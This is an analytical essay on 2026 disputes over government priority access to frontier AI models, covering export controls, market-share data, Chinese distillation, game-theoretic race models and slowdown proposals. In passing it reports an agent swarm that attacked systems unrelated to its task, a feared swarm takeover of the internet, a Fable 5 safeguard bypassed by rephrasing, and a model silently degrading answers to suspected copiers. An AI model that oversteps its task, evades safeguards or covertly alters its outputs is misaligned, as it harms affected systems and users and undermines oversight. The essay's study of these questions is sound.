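The government can, however, take a model away from everyone else, which no AI company can do to a competitor. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei realized after the Commerce Department's export-control order in June that Anthropic would have to take its newest models offline, and he called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal. CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate, and the models came back only after various agency heads approved further fixes.

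If only one company's model can do a job, its executives can decide whether the government does that job at all, and voters cannot remove them. The Pentagon had depended on Claude for classified work, though Michael's claim that Anthropic wants to "control the system of government we have" is hyperbole. Companies can also influence the government by advising it. Biddle found that all four of the Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts provided for the companies to advise on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of frontier models, including their own. Khlaaf calls this a conflict of interest and would prefer independent assessment. She is also troubled that private corporations decide on safeguards in warfare, which she considers the state's obligation.

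Competition quickly reduces a company's power to refuse. By May 1, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* observed that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in. This weakens both the Pentagon's and Anthropic's arguments. A company with willing rivals has no real veto over the state, so the Pentagon had less to fear from Anthropic's clauses than it claimed. The clauses also protected few citizens, because the government could use a rival's model for surveillance instead. A private limit restrains the government only if one company is far ahead or all the leading companies insist on the same limit.

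### What the comparison with China adds

Supporters of government-first access argue that the Chinese state can simply call on China's AI companies. If so, matching that access would mean taking away American companies' freedom to refuse. Yet both sides describe the competition as partly about protecting such freedoms. Trump's memorandum accuses competitors of deploying AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", and Amodei wants democracies to defeat "autocratic adversaries".

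How much a company's limit would hurt the country's ability to compete with China depends on the use it forbids. Autonomous weapons could matter directly in a war with China, where a side that waits for human approval may be too slow. Letting the Pentagon build them would not obviously make Americans less free, though an unreliable weapon could kill the wrong people. Mass surveillance of Americans might expose some spies but would otherwise do little against China's military, and it would damage the liberties that the competition is meant to protect. The race with China is therefore a fairly good argument against Anthropic's limit on weapons but a poor one against its limit on surveillance, a distinction that the phrase "all lawful purposes" ignores.

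Supporters of government access answer that having the same tools as China's government would not make the American government like it, because elections, courts and the Constitution would still limit how it used them. Michael distinguishes between "the Constitution, and everything else", and puts the document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution in the second category. On this view, people are free when they control their government, and a democracy that loses to an authoritarian rival can't protect anyone's freedom.

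This is a good defense of the contract clause, because a government that buys only from suppliers who accept its terms is behaving like any other large customer. But the argument doesn't justify threatening to take Claude under the Defense Production Act or trying to cut Anthropic off from unrelated business. According to Fortune (2026), Lin wrote in March that the department "could just stop using Claude" if the chain of command was the concern. The administration moved closer to the Chinese system that its supporters describe when it tried to punish a company for refusing.

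The supporters' answer also assumes that courts and legislators know what the agencies are doing, which is doubtful when so much of the work is classified. Just Security lists questions that Congress should ask, such as which authorities the government would rely on for mass surveillance of Americans and whether the FISA court has a full description of the AI systems in use. Congress, unlike Anthropic, can demand answers. A statute on purchased data would also bind every agency and supplier, so commanders would know the rule in advance and companies would have less reason to write their own. Scott urged Congress to pass such a statute before renewing Section 702 of FISA, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications, including messages to and from Americans, without individual warrants.

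## The case that wide release matters more than government priority

Some people accept that the United States is in a race with China but think most of the harm from withholding falls outside the government. They care less about whether the NSA gets a model on its first day than about whether companies, security teams and allies get it promptly. It hardly matters to them whether a developer or an official causes the delay. In their view, even giving the government access first can do harm if everyone else has to wait.

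### Sacks and Zuckerberg on delay

David Sacks, the investor who had helped persuade Trump to scrap a mandatory safety review in May, made this argument publicly after the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. He wrote on X that Trump had promised to win the race by being "pro-innovation" and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

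He went further in July, when Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, topped a web-coding ranking. He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and a push for agencies to approve models before release, adding, "This is how you lose the AI race" (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)). But Moonshot released K3 less than five weeks after the Commerce Department's June 12 order, so it must have been building the model well before American officials began holding releases back. K3 is at most evidence that the American lead was already short, which would make later delays more harmful.

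Sacks had also defended the action against Anthropic earlier in June. He said the administration let Dario Amodei choose between fixing a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards and withdrawing the model, and that Amodei refused to fix it. Anthropic disputes this, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Sacks could coherently reply that he favors "targeted" measures and objects only to general approval of releases, but the June order ended with two models offline for every customer worldwide.

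Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an August manifesto that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add "significant risk to American leadership", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He argued that even a small lead is valuable because rivals copy and absorb breakthroughs within months (Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout* (2026)). The June executive order allows agencies a head start of up to about a month, but it need not delay a public release by that long, because a developer can use the same time to finish its own testing.

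Zuckerberg does not object to officials seeing models early and wants them to know about new capabilities in time to harden critical systems, according to Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*, but he prefers "close proactive collaboration" to a fixed review period. He is more worried that one government or company will control the strongest AI. Meta also has a commercial interest, because flexible rules for open models would help it compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechCentral.ie.

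### How a late release could slow the next model

A late release doesn't by itself shorten the American lead in capability, because the developer's staff can keep using the model to build its successor. Zuckerberg's month of delay could end that lead only if it slowed this work.

Limits on wide release would most likely harm competitiveness by leaving developers with less money for computing power, which they pay for out of sales and out of investment that depends on expected sales. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that the June interventions were "hugely bearish", because investors may value a lab less if officials can hold up its best product. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might "think twice" about shipping a model if an order like the one against Anthropic could cost it billions.

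Users also find problems that testers miss. According to media reports cited by Fortune, Amazon researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 after its release, by rephrasing a question. Releases also put pressure on rivals. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, credits much of AI's rapid progress to labs' "constant leapfrogging" of one another. Labs have less reason to do this if a competitor's best model is held in review.

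Anthropic's 19-day suspension is the closest thing to a test of the money argument. The company's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures collected by Willison in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Revenue might have risen faster without the suspension, but a company growing at that rate was hardly short of money for its next model. FutureSearch, which forecasts Anthropic's finances, cut its pessimistic estimate of the company's valuation to about $627 billion during the suspension and raised it to nearly $720 billion afterwards, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. A six-month suspension or repeated suspensions could do much more damage, but nobody has observed either.

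### Security teams and allies

In June, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organized an open letter asking the administration to lift its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. More than 30 people from industry and academia signed it (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*), and the number soon reached nearly 150 (Axios, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). The signers said the restrictions had "taken the best models away from defenders" and put American leadership in AI at risk, with no real danger to justify them (PYMNTS, *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*).

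They also argued that other models could match Fable's ability to find bugs and write working exploits. If so, the restrictions did little to stop attackers, but defenders could also have used those other models. They can't easily claim both that Fable was replaceable and that losing it did great harm. Stamos made a better argument about the precedent. He told Axios that the government had in effect ruled that American models "can't do defensive security research". A developer that believes this may train its next model to refuse such work, and defenders would then lose the ability permanently rather than for 19 days.

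Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber strategist, develops the same concern in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. He cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind, which leaves little time for patching, and he thinks the restrictions risk wasting that time. He wants as many defenders as possible to have the models "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way", and compares this to open-source software and the bounties companies pay for bug reports.

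The comparison works for software whose maintainers fix bugs quickly. It is less reassuring for a water utility that patches once a year, because an attacker with the same model could exploit a flaw before the utility fixes it. Ferren partly allows for this. He wants the government to pay for access where companies won't and to arrange testing of neglected industrial control systems.

His other concern is allies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned the leaders of the G7 countries that the June order showed the danger of relying on American models. A customer who downloads an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, which is an advantage for a foreign government or bank planning years ahead. RUSI had predicted that such customers would look for alternatives, and the suspension offered a chance to test that prediction.

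### Did customers switch in June?

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to competing models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), published on a personal website, tracked each vendor's share of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and suspended it on June 12. Within days the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model.

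| Share of OpenRouter tokens | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

GLM seems to have grown mostly at the expense of other Chinese models, although *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that it took Anthropic's share. Together, the five Chinese vendors had 67.6% of tokens in the week of the suspension and 65.8% two weeks later. Anthropic's share fell about three percentage points from its peak, but that peak came in the week of the Fable launch. Because total traffic was growing, Anthropic still handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, compared with roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable came out.

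The daily figures also support this. When Fable went offline, Z.ai already had an older model, GLM-5.1, on the market. GLM-5.1's traffic fell over the weekend, was still below normal on Monday, June 15, and rose sharply only on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. If users had been desperate for a replacement, GLM-5.1's traffic should have jumped as soon as Fable went offline.

Vercel, a company that routes AI requests for business software, measures spending as well as tokens. Anthropic's share of spending rose from 61% in April to 65% in May, according to Vercel data reposted by Host Hunters (2026). Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) reports a share of 61% in June, and Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — August 2026* (2026) reports 65% in July. The suspension could have caused the June dip, but the dip only returned Anthropic to its April share. Total spending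 grew by 27% in June, so customers spent about 19% more on Anthropic's models than in May.

American companies were moving toward Chinese models well before June, mainly because of price. They had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since early February, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025, according to Quartz (2026). An OpenRouter analyst said these models cost 60 to 90% less than the best American ones. Bloomberg put the share at about 60% in July, when Anthropic's models were available again, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash, for example, gives "lower-level work" to Kimi because it is cheaper and, in the company's view, better (Fortune, 2026).

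OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, so its data exaggerates how willing most businesses are to switch. Of the AI-buying companies whose bills the payments firm Ramp tracks, only 6.1% paid for a platform serving open models in July, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune (2026)). Token counts also overstate how much cheap models contribute to the industry's income. On Vercel, open-weight models handled 29% of tokens in June but accounted for less than 4% of spending.

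These figures rule out a rush from Anthropic to Chinese models on these two platforms during those 19 days, but they cannot settle Ferren's point about allies. A ministry that decided in June to build its next system on Qwen would not appear in that month's traffic, and neither would a bank that arranged a Chinese backup for the next suspension.

### The objection from distillation

Wide release also gives Chinese developers something to copy. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" on its answers. The developer needs only the teacher's outputs, which anyone with an account can collect. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, therefore proposes that the Pentagon place liaisons inside AI companies and, when they see a breakthrough, negotiate a period of exclusive use before the public gets the model.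 Zuckerberg's own premise that rivals absorb breakthroughs within months of seeing them supports this proposal, because those months would begin at public release.

On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop AI, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They described millions of exchanges spread over many accounts to avoid detection. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that operators also used fraudulent accounts and a gray market of relay services, and prompted models to output reasoning that their developers keep hidden.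 The agencies said that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that Beijing ordered it.

American officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a July meeting in Chengdu. The Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A spokesman for China's embassy in Washington later dismissed the September advisory as an attack on the country's AI development.

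Distillation is a standard technique. Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation in the same week that he accused Moonshot of copying Fable (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). American developers also build products on Chinese open models (Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026)). Neither point excuses fake accounts or broken terms of service, or settles how much of China's progress came from copying.

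### How much does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and each side had an obvious reason to prefer its answer.

Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* makes a more technical argument that distillation plays a smaller role. Distillation mostly helps early in training, when a model learns to imitate good answers. Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from its scores. This later stage accounts for a growing part of the final performance, so copied answers matter less than they used to. Lambert thinks they help most when a model enters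 a field where American labs are far ahead. That exception matters for national security, because an American model might be far ahead in a dangerous new ability.

The amount of copying is not trivial by Lambert's estimate that datasets for the imitation stage contain around a million prompts. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security. Many of those exchanges may have been useless for training, but the three companies could fill several such datasets with the rest. However, the number of exchanges does not show how much the companies' models improved.

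The agencies say that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K3 and an earlier Kimi model. But the public had access to Fable for only about 18 days (three in June and 15 in July) before K3 came out on July 16. Lambert thinks this was too late for Fable to have made a difference. If so, Moonshot could have harvested Fable's answers, as the agencies allege, without gaining much from them in time for K3, and a later release of Fable would not have delayed K3. Earlier American models may still have helped Moonshot a good deal.

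### What a month's delay buys in each case

Suppose an American lab finishes a model, gives it to agencies at once, and releases it to everyone else a month later. If Chinese labs depend on copying, they might match the model six months after its public release. If they rely on their own research, they might match it six months after the American lab finishes it, regardless of when the public gets it. The table gives each group's head start over China under these invented numbers.

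| | China relies on copying | China relies on its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies, immediate public release | 6 months | 6 months |
| Agencies, public release a month later | 7 months | 6 months |
| Other American users, immediate public release | 6 months | 6 months |
| Other American users, public release a month later | 6 months | 5 months |

If copying drives China's progress, supplying agencies privately for a month preserves the American advantage better than releasing the model to everyone. Agencies gain an extra month's lead over China, and other Americans start later but keep the same lead as before. If Chinese labs mostly rely on their own research, the private month adds nothing to the agencies' lead, while hospitals and power companies lose a month in which to patch their systems. In both cases the developer loses a month of sales, which the Pentagon could offset by paying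 for its exclusive period.

According to the Reuters investigation, distillation can carry over selected skills but not a leading model's full capabilities. An exclusive period therefore makes most sense for a model with a new ability that is dangerous and easy to copy, and least sense for a general improvement over the previous model. Access also has to stay exclusive during that period, and Ferren reports that unauthorized users had got into restricted American models even before the June order.

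Developers can also try to stop the copying without delaying a release. The three agencies suggest that developers secretly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Anthropic had tried something similar with Fable 5, and apologized on June 11 after users discovered that it was silently limiting the model's responses to people suspected of copying. Ferren wants the government to curb distillation, but he warns that allies won't adopt a model whose developer can quietly make it worse. A foreign bank that an American company mistakes for a distiller would get bad answers without knowing why, and Qwen would look more attractive.

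## The case that the race argument itself increases the danger

Most people in these disputes agree that the United States should stay ahead of China but disagree about how. Others think that hurrying because China is close makes a disaster or a war more likely, whoever is ahead. In their view, a small lead is a reason for more care, because two rivals who know they are nearly level are both tempted to skip precautions.

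Some also doubt that the lead is worth so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, logistics and alliances matter too. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

### A mathematical model of the race

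*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models when competition pushes AI developers to take risks. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

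Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility toward the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his coauthors look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

In a race between two totally hostile teams (e = 1) with µ = 2, skill can add up to two points to a team's score and recklessness only one. In the first case, neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each expects to win half the time. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2, and a win is worth at most 1, so it gains at most ε/2. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/2. The gain never exceeds the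 loss, so both teams take full precautions.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by e. If the leader were any more careful, the second team could overtake it by being more reckless, and would do so because it has nothing to lose. When e is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 has a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Averaged over the leads that chance might produce, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

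| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, e = 1 | Risk of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 23% |

Less hostility makes everyone safer when the teams know something about their capabilities. More competitors can greatly increase the risk. With total hostility and no information, the formulas give a risk of zero for two teams and 60% for five. More information usually raises the risk too, but it can also lower it. If µ is 1 and e is 0.5, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know each other's.

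In this model, the leader takes the most risk when a rival is close behind, which is the situation people describe when they say "China is close." A leader far enough ahead can take full precautions, which is an argument for widening the lead by means that don't reduce safety, such as chip export controls, but not for slowing down as such. The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the race has a single winner and that nobody can correct a fault after seeing it, whereas real developers release several models a year and have repaired some of their mistakes.

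### *The Manhattan Trap*

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between governments to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous if two assumptions made by people who want America to race are true. Superintelligence here means an AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first assumption is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves.

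The first danger is war. A superintelligence that could disable China's nuclear deterrent would threaten the Chinese state's survival, so China might attack American data centers or chip plants before America could build one. America could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't grasp what was at stake, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but enormous data centers are hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off on attacking because they expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety work.

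The race would also make it harder to keep control of the AI. If progress were gradual, other countries could keep up, and no one would gain a decisive advantage. A decisive advantage therefore depends on a sudden leap in ability, which leaves the least time to develop controls. And if the American project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country, which would defeat the purpose of protecting democracy from China.

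Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. With those payoffs, even very imperfect inspection could provide enough trust for both to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

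The conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. If a government thought that winning alone was worth 12, it would race even if it fully trusted its rival. A president who was confident of controlling superintelligence might well think so. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that would race because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence but a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. They answer that an agreement could lower the chance of China building one. Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies that would have to comply, is less sure about inspection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he puts coordination with authoritarian governments last among his three steps and warns of "the challenges of verifying compliance". Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would get harder if developers learned to train superintelligence across many small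 sites or with much less computing power.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect that no state will try to seize a dominant position through AI, because each knows its rivals could derail the project by covert sabotage, cyberattack or, in the extreme, bombing. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, and deny that they advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

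*Against racing to AGI* (2025) classes MAIM as an alternative to racing, because both sides slow down. But it warns that MAIM could become dangerously unstable if AI projects grew so resistant to hacking and other sabotage that the only remaining threat was a missile strike. In a commentary cited by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets out changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. The 2026 paper argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

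MAIM also lacks the clear threshold that nuclear deterrence has. Governments can tell whether a nuclear weapon has gone off much more easily than they can tell from outside whether a data center is training a better office assistant or a system meant to secure dominance. A government that guesses wrong might start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

### Do these arguments apply to a model that already exists?

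The disputes of 2026 were mostly about who could use models that companies had already built. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of keeping a general technological lead, which they say need not involve such a race. Letting the NSA use Mythos falls under the aim of keeping a lead, because a month's head start in finding software flaws is useful but nowhere near a decisive advantage over a nuclear power.

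The race model doesn't fit this case well either, because it assumes that a team's level of safety is set while the team builds its AI. By the time an agency asks for a finished system, the developer has already taken most of the risks of building it. Granting the request can't make the system more likely to deceive people, but it can put the system where deception does more harm.

Access could still affect the next model, because developers will have less time to find faults like those of Mythos 5 if agencies insist on getting each release within days. Hegseth's instruction to treat slowness as a worse danger than "imperfect alignment" comes close to choosing a lower safety level because of a rival. But developers don't always give in to competitive pressure. OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models in 2026 despite intense competition.

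China's reaction also depends on what an agency does with the model. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists think stability requires each power to remain vulnerable to the other. Patching American hospitals' computers would hardly alarm them, but using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese military networks might, especially if Beijing couldn't tell whether the NSA was looking for a way into its nuclear command system. The argument that racing provokes conflict therefore applies much more to offensive hacking than to defense.

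MAIM could support giving the NSA such a model, because deterrence by sabotage requires each side to be able to sabotage the other, and a model that finds software flaws would help with that. But the same model can also harden American AI labs against Chinese hackers, and *Against racing to AGI* implies that if both countries secured their labs thoroughly, they would be left threatening each other with missiles. This shows how hard it would be to keep this kind of deterrence stable, though it isn't a reason to reject a security patch today.

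### Proposals to slow down together

If the danger comes from racing to build new models, the obvious remedy is for the competitors to slow down together. Amodei proposed this in September 2026. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

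His first step is for each company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law hinders this. Last, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but more slowly. In a second essay, he added a speed limit on self-improving AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

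*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September essay. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. That's a fair reason for suspicion, since a slower race could protect whoever is in front, but it isn't a reason to think the danger is imaginary.

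On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. In a comment on the proposal, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because a limit that moves up whenever companies say they are ready may restrain very little. How much it restrains them depends on who judges the safeguards and whether a company that fails must stop.

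The proposal also needs a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so companies could agree not to go below a given value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

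Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he thought perplexity had drawbacks as a limit. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. A company could obey the limit and still build a model that is much better at hacking by doing more reinforcement learning.

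A shared limit would also be a form of withholding. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon bought a model from a rival. If every American company stopped at the same point, none would have a stronger model to sell, so the effect on competitiveness with China would depend almost entirely on whether Chinese companies also stopped.

Governments have so far promised less. On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. The signers also promised common evaluation methods and faster warnings about serious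 incidents. The text sets no limit on capability or speed and doesn't mention military use.

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Without the United States and China, the Paris Call can't do much to slow the race between them. Its evaluation methods could still be useful if the two countries later wanted to verify an agreement.

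### China's response

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Alongside the slowdown plan, Amodei had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy observer, told the state-run Global Times that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead over it. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

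The researcher Liu Shaoshan said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". Americans who want their government to have first access to the best models use much the same reasoning. If Beijing also sees Anthropic as part of the American state, it will take a proposal from Amodei as one from a rival power, even while the Pentagon is trying to get rid of his company's products.

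A party newspaper chose these researchers, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese experts generally think. Still, any Chinese negotiator could make Xiang's complaint. In the race model, chip controls make the leader safer by widening its lead, but they may also increase the hostility that makes everyone more reckless. Amodei is betting that the first effect is larger.

The United States and China have reached at least one narrow understanding about military AI. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which required neither side to give up anything it wanted. A promise to slow AI development would be more valuable and much harder to get, because both sides would have to give up a great deal.

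### The case against restraint

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) states the main objection in its title. Officials commonly believe that American labs are six months ahead. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If the officials are right, a one-year delay by American labs would let China reach such a level six months before America, provided Chinese labs didn't slow down. Chinese labs might slow down somewhat, since they copy from American models, but nobody knows by how much. Anthropic itself argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. Its plan can meet these aims only if export controls hold China back or China agrees to slow down.

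Mutual restraint is even harder to arrange when it concerns government use. Katzke and Futerman, who are optimistic about a treaty on superintelligence, think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Military and civilian uses of a general-purpose model look almost the same, and inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart would learn military secrets. Satellites can spot an enormous data center, but not whether a Chinese intelligence officer is using Qwen. If the United States denied its agencies a model in the hope that China would do the same, it would have almost no way to check whether China had. Withholding the model therefore has to make sense even if China does nothing in return, for instance because the model is unreliable.

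Weakness can also invite conflict. If Chinese leaders believed they could cripple American power grids and communications while their own networks stayed safe, they might be more willing to risk a war over Taiwan. Bauschard accepts this, since he wants democracies to keep enough military and technological strength to deter an attack. The United States can do that without the overwhelming superiority that would frighten China into striking first. But neither government can be sure how much strength would deter the other without provoking it.

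## Giving governments early access under conditions

Few officials will agree to go without strong models if China gives nothing in return. Many people therefore look for terms that let agencies see and use those models early, let developers keep their safeguards, and make both sides accountable. American officials and companies tried several such arrangements in 2026. A good arrangement would give officials warning of dangerous new abilities, provide agencies with a usable model, limit misuse, and cover undisclosed models as well as those about to go on sale. These aims can conflict, because misuse gets harder to prevent as more people use a model.

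### Executive Order 14409

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, defines a "covered frontier model" as one that passes the NSA's classified hacking threshold. The NSA's director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, before deciding that a model qualifies. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still working on the model.

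The government gets up to 30 days of early access, under conditions on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property. The conditions can also cover how officials use the model, a concession from an administration that fought Anthropic over use restrictions. The developer and officials together choose which "other trusted partners" get the model next.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must then wait. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, from June 26 to July 9.

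Developers can decline to take part, and the order doesn't let officials block a release, because Trump specified that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. This clause doesn't ban licensing, though, and an agency can still block a model under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later with export controls. A developer also can't use the order to challenge the NSA director's decision in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

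The draft that Trump scrapped in May would have required a 90-day review and given the government formal authority to evaluate models, according to The Next Web. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that some officials had favored giving the government first access without the power to block a release, which is roughly what Trump signed.

If American labs lead by six months, a 90-day wait could use up half that lead and a 30-day wait a sixth, assuming the developer would otherwise have released the model at once. Ninety days is also longer than the nine weeks between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its release of Fable 5, so officials might still have been reviewing one model when its successor was ready. But the Congressional Research Service warns that a short review can miss things. The UK AI Security Institute found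 Mythos 5's worst behavior within days in July, but its researchers did not publish their explanation until October, which suggests that a month may be enough time to find a serious fault but not to understand it.

### The unpublished framework

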